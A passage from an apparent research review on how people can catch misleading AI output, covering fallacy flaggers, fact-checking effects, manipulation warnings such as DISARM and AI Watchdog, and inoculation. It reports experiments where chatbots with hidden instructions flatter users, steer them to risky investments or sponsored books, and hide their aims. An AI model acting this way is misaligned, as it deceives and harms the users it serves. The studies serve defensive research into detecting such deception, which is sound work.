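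People may also trust a conclusion more if they think they reached it themselves. Fischer and colleagues regard greater confidence as a benefit of questions because it can motivate people to think harder about a decision. But they also cite a study in which showing physicians the evidence for and against a diagnosis made them more confident in their final decisions while doing little to improve their accuracy. If questions have the same effect, they could make people misled by a deceptive AI harder to correct.

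Chan and colleagues found that people who had answered misleading questions were more confident in their false memories than the control group. Those questioned by the chatbot that confirmed their answers were about twice as confident as the control group. Confidence in true memories didn't change. But no group was simply told that the robbers had come by car, so the experiment can't show whether answering a leading question makes people more confident than hearing the same falsehood as a statement.

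Danry and colleagues tested accurate questions about arguments, and Chan and colleagues tested misleading questions about memories. A trial of misleading questions about arguments would fill the gap. Judges would all read the same true and false arguments, along with either questions from an honest AI, questions from a deceptive AI, the deceptive AI's points as plain statements, or no help. Researchers would measure how often judges accepted each kind of argument and how confident they were. They could then show judges the correct answers with evidence, to see whether those who had answered misleading questions changed their minds more slowly than those who had read misleading statements.

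## Automatic flags for fallacies and errors

A well-chosen question still leaves the judge to work out whether a step is wrong. Software can instead check every step of an argument and mark the ones that look wrong, which shows the judge where to look if the marks are accurate.

A flagging system first splits the text into claims and the inferences that connect them. It then classifies each piece, for example as supported, false or an instance of a particular fallacy. Finally, it marks the words that contain the suspected problem and shows a label or a short critique. (Some tools for physicians use colours to show confidence, and the warning systems DISARM and AI Watchdog check a chatbot's messages during a conversation.)

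A system that only compares claims with reliable sources would find nothing to flag in the bus-tour explanation for the "Abort-a-Palooza" headline. A system that also checks inferences should flag the step from the tour to the headline. But that step rests on an unstated assumption, and the later stages will have nothing to flag unless the software supplies that assumption when it splits the text.

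*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a claim-checking system built at Google DeepMind. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains how they bear on each claim, and rates each claim and then the whole sentence. The system does this 50 times and takes the most common rating. Its confidence is the share of usable runs that gave that rating.

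### How many flags are right

Suppose an AI's argument has 100 steps, five of which are wrong, and a checker flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the sound ones. On average, it flags four wrong steps and 9.5 sound ones, and misses one wrong step. Only about 30% of its flags are right, because the argument has far more sound steps than wrong ones.

The share changes with the number of errors and the rate of false alarms:

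| Wrong steps per 100 | Sound steps marked | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right | Unmarked steps that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 16 | 8 | 67% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1% | 4 | 0.95 | 81% | 1.1% |

As an AI's arguments improve, a larger share of the flags on them will be false unless the checker improves too.

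Flags can save a lot of work even when most of them are wrong. In the earlier bridge example, one in 20 arguments had a false step among its 60 steps. The engineer needed five minutes to check a step and recognised a false one half the time, so a full check was worthwhile only if avoiding an error was worth more than 200 hours of work. The checker described above would flag about six steps per argument and would catch a false step 80% of the time. By checking only those six steps, the engineer would spend half an hour and find 40% of the errors (80% × 50%), so the threshold would fall to about 25 hours.

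But only about one flag in 150 would be right. An engineer who checked a hundred flags and found no errors might reasonably conclude that the checker was useless, even if the next hundred were worth checking.

### The accuracy of fallacy detectors

The paper on the browser extension *Iffy-Or-Not* tested a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on 531 examples of five fallacies and 99 scientific facts. The fallacies were personal attacks, questionable causes, and appeals to authority, popularity and emotion. The model gave the right label about 85% of the time. The detailed results imply that it recognised 97% of the fallacies as fallacies, though it sometimes named the wrong kind, and that it wrongly flagged only four of the facts.

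That is much better than the hypothetical checker, but the test was easier than checking a real argument. The fallacies came from a collection based on student quiz websites, where examples tend to be clear. The facts weren't arguments, so the test doesn't show how often the model would wrongly flag a sound argument. The developers also left hasty generalisation, the fallacy in the earlier video-game argument, out of the extension because the model handled it badly.

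The extension shows users an accuracy figure of 84%, which they could easily take to mean that 84% of its flags are right. If a checker correctly classified 84% of wrong steps and 84% of sound ones, and 5% of steps were wrong, only about 22% of its flags would be right.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, tested newer models on comments about news articles. Each model rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5:

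| Model | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

When people rated the same comments without any information about the author, their average ratings for sound and fallacious comments differed by about 1.4 points, slightly more than the best model's. These averages don't give a detection rate, because they don't show how much the two sets of ratings overlapped. A detection rate would also depend on whose labels count as correct, since experts disagreed substantially about the fallacies in this collection. Later models may do better, but agreement with one set of labels will still be an imperfect measure.

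### Why people ignore flags

People may stop paying attention to flags that are usually wrong, as physicians with alert fatigue do. The evidence about flags on arguments is less direct. In the user study of *Iffy-Or-Not*, 18 people read two discussions from a Reddit forum for debating opinions, one with the extension and one without. They had 15 minutes per discussion to choose two dubious passages and write a message about each for later readers.

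The extension marked suspected fallacies, suggested searches and showed questions about the marked passages. People started an average of 4.1 searches with it and 2.9 without it, and 13 of the 18 found the task easier. Some of the extra searches only required a click on a suggestion. The study did not measure whether people became better at telling good arguments from bad.

Users gradually stopped using some features when the extension missed unsupported statements or produced irrelevant questions, so missed errors, like false alarms, can put people off. Some users also found the highlights messy and the explanations long-winded or too technical.

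Other users objected to the extension's purpose. One thought a forum was a place for opinions, and that opinions didn't need to be assessed by software. Another wanted simple answers and was frustrated to get more questions. Several participants said they would rather use such a tool for news or journal articles. People checking an AI's work for their job might be more patient.

Flags can also make people reject true conclusions. Three participants said they had treated something as false because it contained a fallacy. The Newsmax headline shows why this is a mistake, since it was true even though the argument for it was invalid. A label such as "this reason doesn't support the conclusion" might cause less confusion than the name of a fallacy, because it doesn't imply that the conclusion is false.

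One participant worried that people would look only at the highlights and assume everything else was accurate. The developers suggest letting people read the text first and then request the highlights, perhaps after a short delay. They have not tested this design, which would combine flags with cognitive forcing.

### Greater trust in unmarked text

Warnings on some false claims can make claims without warnings seem more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered accuracy ratings of those headlines by 0.032. These participants rated headlines without a warning 0.011 higher than the control group did, whether the headlines were true or false.

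Both effects are small, but fact-checkers can't check everything people publish, so most false headlines may never get a warning. With effects of these sizes, warnings would lower average belief in false headlines only if more than about a quarter of those headlines carried one.

A second experiment used a more noticeable stamp and asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline. In one group, three quarters of the false headlines carried the word "FALSE". In another, three quarters of the true headlines also carried the word "TRUE". The shares of headlines that people would consider sharing were:

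| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a stamp | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines with a stamp | – | – | 46.0% |

When only false headlines had stamps, 38% of participants thought that fact-checkers had verified the rest. When there were also stamps for true headlines, 16% did, and the implied truth effect disappeared. A flagging system could similarly distinguish the steps it has checked and found sound from those it couldn't assess.

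Labelling some AI-generated images has a similar side effect, making unlabelled images more credible. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images. Labels on three of those six made people less likely to think that the events shown in those three had happened. Unlabelled images gained about a fifth as much credibility as labelled ones lost. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels also reduced belief in posts whose claims were true, perhaps because people confused a fake image with a false claim.

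Trusting unmarked text more is sometimes justified. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that a rational reader who thinks fact-checkers may have examined a headline should believe it more if it has no warning. The argument is stronger when an automatic checker has examined every step. In the hypothetical argument with five wrong steps, an unmarked step has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, compared with 5% before the check.

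But a single wrong step can make an argument fail. If the checker catches each of the five errors independently, it has a 67% chance of missing at least one. A judge who checks only the flagged steps could correct every error the checker found and still accept a false conclusion.

### When the checker is wrong

A wrong verdict from a checker can make people doubt accurate content. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT 3.5, which checked the headlines, called 18 of the 20 false ones false and was unsure about the other two. But it called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about 13.

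DeVerna and colleagues asked some participants whether they believed each headline, shown either without a fact-check or with ChatGPT's response below it. Seeing the responses lowered belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false by about 13 percentage points. ChatGPT's uncertain responses raised belief in the two false headlines by about nine points. They report no significant change in belief where ChatGPT was right.

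ChatGPT's responses did not improve discernment, measured as H − F (the estimate was a drop of 4.5 points, which could be due to chance). Human-written fact-checks raised it by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in true headlines. People also need to know which claims they can accept, so a checker that only looks for errors would miss this benefit.

The results for particular kinds of mistake are based on very few headlines, and ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model that often lacked information about recent events. A newer system that searches the web should confirm far more true headlines. The effect of ChatGPT's uncertain responses is still a useful warning for designers. Those responses often said that the event was possible but that ChatGPT had no information about it, and readers may have taken this as weak support. Wording such as "I found no evidence either way" would be harder to misread.

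Letting people choose when to see a fact-check doesn't necessarily solve the problem. People in another group could click to see ChatGPT's response. They were about 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had looked at the response than when they hadn't, even if ChatGPT had correctly called it false. The responses may not have caused the belief, since people might have looked mostly at headlines they already found plausible.

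A deceiver could also mislabel accurate content. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports Hameleers and Marquart's finding that malicious misinformation labels can make authentic content seem less credible. Judges therefore need some way to check a flag, such as a quotation with a link to its source.

What readers believe about an argument's author can also affect whether they notice its flaws. In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, 505 people rated the logic of 32 news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. The researchers told different groups that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, and told one group nothing. People with AI assistance had actually written all the comments.

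Participants rated fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 on average if they thought a human had written them, and 3.37 if they thought a human had written them with AI assistance. The average was 2.53 if they thought an AI had written the comments and 2.40 if there was no label. Ratings of sound comments were similar in every group, so the human labels reduced people's ability to tell sound comments from fallacious ones. People who saw those labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

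A deceiver could use this by presenting an AI's argument as a person's work. The experiment doesn't show whether people would react differently to a flag they thought a human had written, because the labels were about who wrote the comments, not the flags. The comparison between ChatGPT's fact-checks and human ones doesn't settle this either, since their content and accuracy also differed.

### Critiques, verdicts and evidence

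A critique gives the judge more information than a coloured mark, but it is also an argument that could mislead. In 2022, OpenAI researchers trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which writes critiques of computer code. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. More thorough critiques also tended to include more invented problems, so critiques involve the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms as flags.

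Jain and colleagues studied a more recent form of help, in which people used the Google DeepMind system to check sentences from the AI model Gemini's answers to real users. The system alone rated 87.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences correctly. People working alone rated 75.1% correctly, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict of several people on each sentence.

The system was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where at most 62% of its runs agreed. It judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority verdict of people working alone was correct for 71.3%. Using the human verdict on these sentences and the system's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

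The researchers then tested nine kinds of help on difficult sentences, with about 72 people in each group. Some people saw only the system's search results, some also saw the quotations it had selected, and others saw its reasons, its ratings or its confidence. On the 280 sentences, the shares that people rated correctly were:

| Help | When the system's rating was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
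| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasons and ratings | 86% | significantly lower than with no help |

Reasons and ratings helped people most when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so they produced no clear overall benefit. Quotations without a verdict helped when the system's rating was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. When each answer is scored as agreeing or disagreeing with the system's rating, whether or not people saw that rating, d' (a measure of discernment) rose from about 0.85 to 1.18 with quotations, and response bias changed little.

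People relied too much on the system even though the interface warned them in several places that the evidence and summaries could be misleading and that a rating could be incorrect. Showing people a case for each verdict avoided overreliance but didn't help them when the system was right. They may have ignored both cases.

A quotation can be useful even when the system draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the system finds the right source, which gives the year a bridge opened, but takes that as the year construction began. A judge who reads the quotation can notice the mistake, but might miss it if shown only a confident explanation.

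Accuracy reached 91.3% when the researchers used the system's verdicts on the easier sentences and combined the verdicts of several people who had quotations to help them on the rest. But the help became less useful as people gained practice. In a later round, people working alone rated 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer improved accuracy, and seeing the system's full output, including its ratings and confidence, made people less accurate than those without help.

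The researchers tested help on sentences where the system was least reliable, so these results don't show that verdicts are always harmful. Verdicts would be more useful where the system is usually right. The task was also easier than checking a long argument, since a quotation from a reliable source can often settle whether a single sentence is true. For a step in a technical argument, comparable evidence might be an independent calculation or the earlier line that the step contradicts. It is unclear whether people would use that evidence as well as they used quotations.

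### Errors shared by the checker and the AI

A checker that makes the same mistakes as the AI it checks may miss the errors it is needed to catch. For example, if both models had learned only from text written before Biden visited American troops in Poland, the checker would probably accept the false explanation that he had never visited them. A checker that searched recent news would have a good chance of finding the error.

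Two models are likely to share errors if they learned from similar text, lack the same information or received the same misleading instructions. A copy of the original model has all the same gaps in knowledge, although it may still detect an arithmetic error on a second pass. Checkers that use other methods, such as running the code, repeating a calculation or looking up a source, are less likely to repeat the mistake, but they can still fail if they start from the same false data.

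Suppose the judge adds a second checker that also misses 20% of errors. If the two checkers' misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors will escape both. If they miss the same errors, 20% will still escape, and the second checker only makes the review seem more thorough. A second checker can also add false flags. If each checker wrongly flags 10% of sound steps, and these mistakes are unrelated, 19% of sound steps will get at least one false flag.

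Agreement between AI systems can be persuasive even when they are wrong, as it was for the question-answering teams in the first section. A judge should therefore ask whether the systems reached their answers by different methods before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

Running the same checker many times has a similar limitation. It can correct random mistakes, but not a mistake that appears in every run. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that their system made about 236 mistakes on the full set of sentences. More than half of these, about 125, were on sentences where over 62% of the runs agreed. Sending people only the sentences with less agreement would leave these mistakes uncorrected.

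People are useful as checkers partly because they make different mistakes from AI systems. In the same study, people's accuracy fell less than the system's on sentences where the system had low confidence. Nahar and colleagues found that people were relatively lenient towards hasty generalisations, while AI models were relatively lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A person and a model could therefore catch some of each other's mistakes, but both could still miss a false premise if neither had the relevant knowledge.

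Designers can measure shared errors by testing a checker on mistakes that the original AI really made. Planted errors can make the checker seem more reliable than it is. For example, it may easily catch a number that researchers changed in a calculation, yet miss a false assumption that the AI would have made by itself. For deceptive arguments, the test should also include false arguments chosen because they seemed convincing, since the checker may fail to flag the same arguments that convince the judge.

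## Warnings during a conversation with a manipulative chatbot

A chatbot can exploit people's vanity or fears without saying anything false, so a system that flags only errors would miss this kind of manipulation. Two systems from 2026, DISARM and AI Watchdog, warn people about such tactics during the conversation.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) describes DISARM, an interface that flags manipulation during a conversation with a chatbot. Suppose someone asks how to manage their savings, and the chatbot has hidden instructions to push them towards risky investments. It tells them that people with their sharp instincts do well to be bold. DISARM puts a small tag under this message to show whether the pressure is emotional, cognitive or social. If the person clicks on the message, DISARM highlights the flattering words, names the tactic, and explains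 how it might work on them and what hidden aim it may serve. A running summary lists the tactics and aims so far and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

The first warning, which is compulsory, appears in the middle of the screen after the chatbot's third message. It says that the chatbot could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explains the tags. After that, people decide when to look at later warnings. Smith and colleagues chose this design after 12 people tried a prototype and mostly ignored a detailed panel beside the chat.

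AI Watchdog is an animated dog that sits next to the chat and barks at suspicious messages. A separate language model checks each exchange for five patterns: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user never raised, and encouraging something harmful. The warning names the suspected pattern and includes a question about the message, but doesn't state the chatbot's goal.

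AI Watchdog relies only on the conversation. In DISARM's experiment, however, the manipulative chatbot wrote a plan before each message, choosing a tactic and an aim, and the interface took its labels from that plan. Smith and colleagues did this to test the warnings separately from a detector's accuracy, but a real manipulator wouldn't reveal its plans.

DISARM also tested a language model that labelled manipulation from the chatbot's messages alone. Its labels hardly agreed with those of two researchers (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers agreed only moderately with each other (0.35 to 0.49). DISARM's results therefore show what warnings can do when the system is told how the chatbot is manipulating people.

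### Revealing a hidden aim

Smith and colleagues had 488 Americans ask the same chatbot for advice on subjects such as overwork and trusting companies with personal data. The chatbot tried to convince each person of a harmful claim, and about half of them used DISARM. Before and after the conversation, everyone rated how true the claim was and how confident they were in that rating.

| | No warnings | DISARM |
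|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's claim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the chatbot's intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Thought the advice was biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |
| Planned to act on some of the advice (1–7) | 4.24 | 3.23 |

People with DISARM moved 12 points less towards the claim, a reduction of 78%. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3), so the warnings could have removed between about half and all of the chatbot's influence. The difference was about half a standard deviation, because people varied widely in how far they moved. Smith and colleagues excluded 12 of the 500 people they recruited, too few to explain an effect of this size.

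The warnings told people which way the chatbot was pushing, so some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The experiment also can't separate the effects of the notice, the tags, the explanations and the summary. The chatbot's influence may have been unusually strong, since the researchers used harmful aims and topics that had produced large shifts in earlier work.

At the end, the researchers told everyone about the hidden aim. People who had seen no warnings then became less willing to act on the advice (3.63, down from 4.24), but they were still more willing than the DISARM group had been before being told. Learning about manipulation during a conversation may help more than learning about it afterwards. However, people may also have been reluctant to contradict the ratings they had just given.

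### Warnings about individual messages

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested AI Watchdog on 150 Americans, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and to research a work presentation about social media. At ten points, hidden instructions made the chatbot use one of the five patterns before the participant made a choice. For example, the chatbot called one hotel "a boutique gem" and described another in a single plain sentence, although the first had lower ratings and cost more.

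Each of the five groups had 30 people. One group had no help. Two learned about the five patterns beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The last two received live warnings. One group could dismiss them, while the other had to answer them in writing before continuing.

| Help | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Lesson beforehand | 60.0% |
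| Lesson and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning | 53.7% |
| Live warning with written reply | 63.0% |

Only the live warning without a written reply significantly reduced how often people followed the chatbot. The reduction was 18 points, and the reported standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 28 points.

The results don't show that this version works better than the others. Both lessons came close to a significant effect (p = 0.073 after correction for multiple comparisons), and the two kinds of live warning didn't differ significantly from each other. Having to write a reply may have distracted people from the chatbot's message, but the researchers didn't measure attention. They also accepted replies of any length or content, so people could get past the warning without thinking about it.

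The hotel choice is the clearest sign of better decisions. Half of the people without help (15) chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% (four) of those with the dismissable warning.

For most of the other choices, refusing the chatbot's advice wasn't clearly better. In the flattery condition, the chatbot praised the participant's taste and then made a suggestion, which could still have been a good one. Someone who turned it down because of the warning resisted the flattery but may have missed a good museum. Part of the 18-point reduction could therefore be underreliance.

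Missing answers add some uncertainty. People left 54 of the 1,500 choices at the end of the two tasks unanswered, and the researchers counted these as refusals. If one group left more blanks than another, counting them this way would distort the comparison between the groups.

### Why the two results differ

DISARM's 78% reduction isn't directly comparable to AI Watchdog's, which is 25% when expressed the same way. DISARM's figure is for the shift in belief from what each person thought before the conversation, so a warning that removed all of the chatbot's influence would reduce it by 100%. The 71.7% in the AI Watchdog experiment includes suggestions that people would have accepted from an honest chatbot, so a warning that removed only the effect of the manipulation would reduce it by less than 100%.

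If they would have accepted half of them without manipulation, then manipulation accounted for only 21.7 points, and the live warning removed 18 of those, or 83%. Nobody in the experiment talked to an honest chatbot, so the real figure is unknown. In standard deviations, AI Watchdog's effect was larger than DISARM's (about 0.95 against 0.50), although an estimate from two groups of 30 could easily be too high.

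DISARM also had advantages that a real system might lack. Everyone had to see its first notice, and its labels came from the chatbot's own plans. AI Watchdog's warnings were brief, some were false alarms, and none disclosed the chatbot's aim. That omission may matter a lot, because someone who learns that a chatbot is meant to get them to take financial risks can discount all of its arguments for doing so, including any the system fails to tag.

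An experiment on political persuasion supports this explanation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Their support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale if they saw no label and by 13.1 points if a label said the content was AI-generated. Nearly all of them knew they were talking to an AI, with or without the label.

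Another group saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which were to argue for a named side, persuade with facts and evidence, and hide this goal. Support in this group rose by only 6.3 points. Adding the instructions reduced persuasion by an estimated 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). People also reported arguing back more in their minds.

It isn't clear which part of the instructions made the difference. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a general warning about persuasion worked about as well with or without a statement of which side the chatbot would take. The British participants may have reacted mainly to the chatbot's method, or to its orders to hide its goal. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out, a chatbot's operator could also make a misleading disclosure, so someone would have to audit it.

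### Noticing manipulation and following it anyway

In the AI Watchdog experiment, people could click a small flag on any message that seemed manipulative. Flagging was the main planned outcome, but 80% of participants didn't flag a single manipulative message. The live warning changed what people chose, but neither it nor any other kind of help significantly increased flagging or people's later sense of how much manipulation there had been.

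People flagged few messages, but they may have noticed more, since flagging was optional and took extra effort. Still, they usually followed the chatbot's suggestions even when it used the pattern they flagged most often, which was claiming human memories or sensations. They flagged 14% of those messages and followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. They flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions that came with those.

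People using DISARM confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They argued with the content of its advice in 28.4% and showed no resistance in 40.5%. These figures appear to include messages sent before the first warning, so they may understate how much people resisted once warned. People who resisted less moved further towards the chatbot's claim, but this could be because those who already found the claim convincing had less reason to argue.

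*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether noticing manipulation protects people. In the experiment, 528 British participants spent up to ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels. The assistant had instructions to promote one of them subtly without lying. Participants then said which novel they would buy.

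Reversing the direction of the steering would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. Afterwards, 61% said the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of them correctly named the book it favoured. The steering still clearly affected them. The effect may have been somewhat weaker than among people who hadn't noticed, but the evidence for a difference was inconclusive (p = 0.09).

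Werner and colleagues asked about the steering only after people had chosen, so some may not have recognised it until they saw the question. Following the assistant wasn't necessarily a mistake either, because the books had similar ratings and prices. Someone who likes realistic stories could sensibly pick *Norwegian Wood* after hearing that it was realistic, even if the assistant was steering them towards it.

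*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used a more realistic task. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers, each chose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 and expected to receive it. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books participants saw as "sponsored". Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

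| How the books were presented | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. The standard errors are consistent with effects ranging from a reduction of about 12 points to a very slight increase. The labelled version also ran about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants. Even a 12-point reduction would leave the chatbot with most of its influence.

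Without a warning, only 22% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books openly, and 15% did when it hid its intent. The chatbot was also less persuasive when it hid its intent, mostly because it praised the sponsored books less and treated the others more fairly.

The labels may have failed because they marked only the sponsored books, while the chatbot did much of its steering by describing the other books flatly or adding reservations about them. These two behaviors were the best predictors of whether someone chose a sponsored book, although Salvi and colleagues didn't vary them experimentally. A better warning might tell shoppers that the chatbot was also playing down the alternatives.

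This could partly explain why revealing the chatbot's instructions worked in the British experiment. People are used to "Sponsored" labels and learn from them only that someone has paid, whereas those who saw the instructions learned that the chatbot was hiding its goal. The decisions also differed, because people discussing a policy could rely on the opinion they already had, while people choosing among unfamiliar books had little to go on except the chatbot's descriptions. Even if they knew the descriptions were biased, they couldn't tell from that which book they would have enjoyed more.

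### Warnings on honest advice

Neither DISARM nor AI Watchdog has been tested with an honest chatbot, so nobody knows how much good advice their warnings would make people reject. In DISARM's experiment, every conversation had a harmful aim.

One result hints that DISARM's warnings could make people distrust other AI assistants too. Among people who had used DISARM, agreement that AI assistants in general have their users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 before the study to 4.18 after the researchers revealed the hidden aim, on a seven-point scale. Agreement barely changed among people who had seen no warnings. However, trust fell by similar amounts in both groups on the other three questions about AI assistants in general.

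AI Watchdog mistakenly warned people about some ordinary advice. People with the dismissable warning received an average of about four alerts on the 18 messages that weren't supposed to be manipulative, nearly a third of all their alerts. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such messages, so most of these alerts were probably false. Participants also made choices after some ordinary messages, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report whether the false alerts affected those choices.

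The live warning reduced acceptance of manipulative suggestions by 18 points. Alerts appeared on 87% of those suggestions, so a rough estimate is that each alert lowered acceptance by 21 points. If false alerts had the same effect and appeared on 23% of ordinary messages, they would reduce acceptance of ordinary suggestions by nearly five points.

If ten of every 100 suggestions were manipulative, the warnings would stop people from following about two of those and about four ordinary ones. They would prevent more manipulative choices than ordinary ones only if more than about a fifth of suggestions were manipulative. The warnings may still be worthwhile below that share, since avoiding one ruinous investment may matter more than missing several good restaurants.

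Even an accurate warning can have a drawback. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that governments might want to use persuasive chatbots to inform people and build support for good policies. If a health service disclosed that its chatbot aimed to persuade people to get vaccinated, some might dismiss sound arguments because of that aim.

Warnings could appear very often in everyday use. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension on 45 people's own conversations with ChatGPT and Claude. A model from a different company checked each reply for 14 kinds of problem, including flattery, overconfidence and invented facts. During the week when warnings were visible, the model flagged 44% of the replies, mostly for minor concerns. People may soon stop reading warnings that appear this often.

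It is also hard to say how many of these warnings were justified. In a test on 100 conversations, the model's labels for whether there was any problem matched the researchers' labels 75% of the time, and another person's matched them 71% of the time. Nearly all users said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily change their behaviour noticeably. Elangovan and colleagues had no comparison group and paid participants extra to rate the warnings, which probably made the participants more attentive than usual.

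For someone checking expert work, a bigger problem is that manipulation and falsehood don't always occur together. In the bridge example, the chatbot could state the false claim in step 43 in a dry, polite message with no flattery or pressure, so a system that detects manipulative tactics would not flag it. An honest chatbot might compliment the engineer on a good question before giving the right answer, and the system would then attach a warning to that answer.

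## Inoculation and prebunking before exposure

A live warning helps only if a detector is running and detects the misleading argument. Inoculation prepares people in advance, so they can answer such an argument without help. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s. He argued that a weakened argument can prepare people to resist a stronger one, just as the weakened virus in a vaccine can prepare the body for a dangerous one.

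Inoculation has two parts. The first, threat, makes people realise that someone may attack a belief they take for granted, which gives them a reason to prepare. The second, refutation in advance, shows them a weak version of the attack and has them learn, or work out, why it is wrong.

Suppose someone believes people should brush their teeth every day. A short text warns them that they may soon read arguments against brushing. It mentions that some toothpastes are abrasive enough to damage enamel, and explains that this is a reason to choose a gentler toothpaste, not to stop brushing. If they later read a long article claiming that daily brushing ruins teeth, they already have an answer to one of its main arguments.

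McGuire compared inoculation with a supportive defence, which only gives people reasons for their belief. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a strong attack changed people's minds less after inoculation than after a supportive defence or no preparation. A meta-analysis of about 50 years of research (Banas and Rains, 2010) confirmed that inoculation makes people more resistant to persuasion. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) adds that the protection extended to arguments the treatment hadn't mentioned.

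Resistance to persuasion isn't the same as good judgment, though, because someone inoculated in favour of a false belief might resist a correction just as well. A person checking an AI's answer may also have no belief to protect yet, because they asked the AI in order to find out.

Inoculating people against a specific claim also requires someone to predict the claim and know that it is false. Researchers have therefore turned to inoculating people against techniques that appear in many misleading messages, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if there were no others. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) argue that teaching people to recognise techniques could protect them against messages nobody has seen yet.

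### Games and videos

In the browser game *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers while keeping a credibility score above zero. The game takes about 15 minutes and covers six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The player chooses which false stories to share and earns a badge for each technique. These stories are the weakened dose, and players learn how each technique works by using it on an imaginary audience. A similar game, *Go Viral!*, takes five minutes and covers three techniques common in misinformation about COVID-19.

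Videos need less effort from the audience. The false-dichotomy video by Roozenbeek and colleagues lasts about 90 seconds. It warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with the technique, and shows harmless, humorous examples. The researchers tested this video and four others on 5,416 Americans. Each person watched an inoculation video or an unrelated one and then rated ten invented social media posts. On average, half of the posts used the technique from the inoculation video.

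The false-dichotomy video made people considerably better at recognising the technique (by 0.68 standard deviations). It had less effect on how well they distinguished trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.32) and on what they were willing to share (0.22). But the researchers counted a post as untrustworthy if it used the technique, even if nothing in it was false. One of their examples presents better schooling and action on street crime as the only two options, but contains no factual claim that anyone could check.

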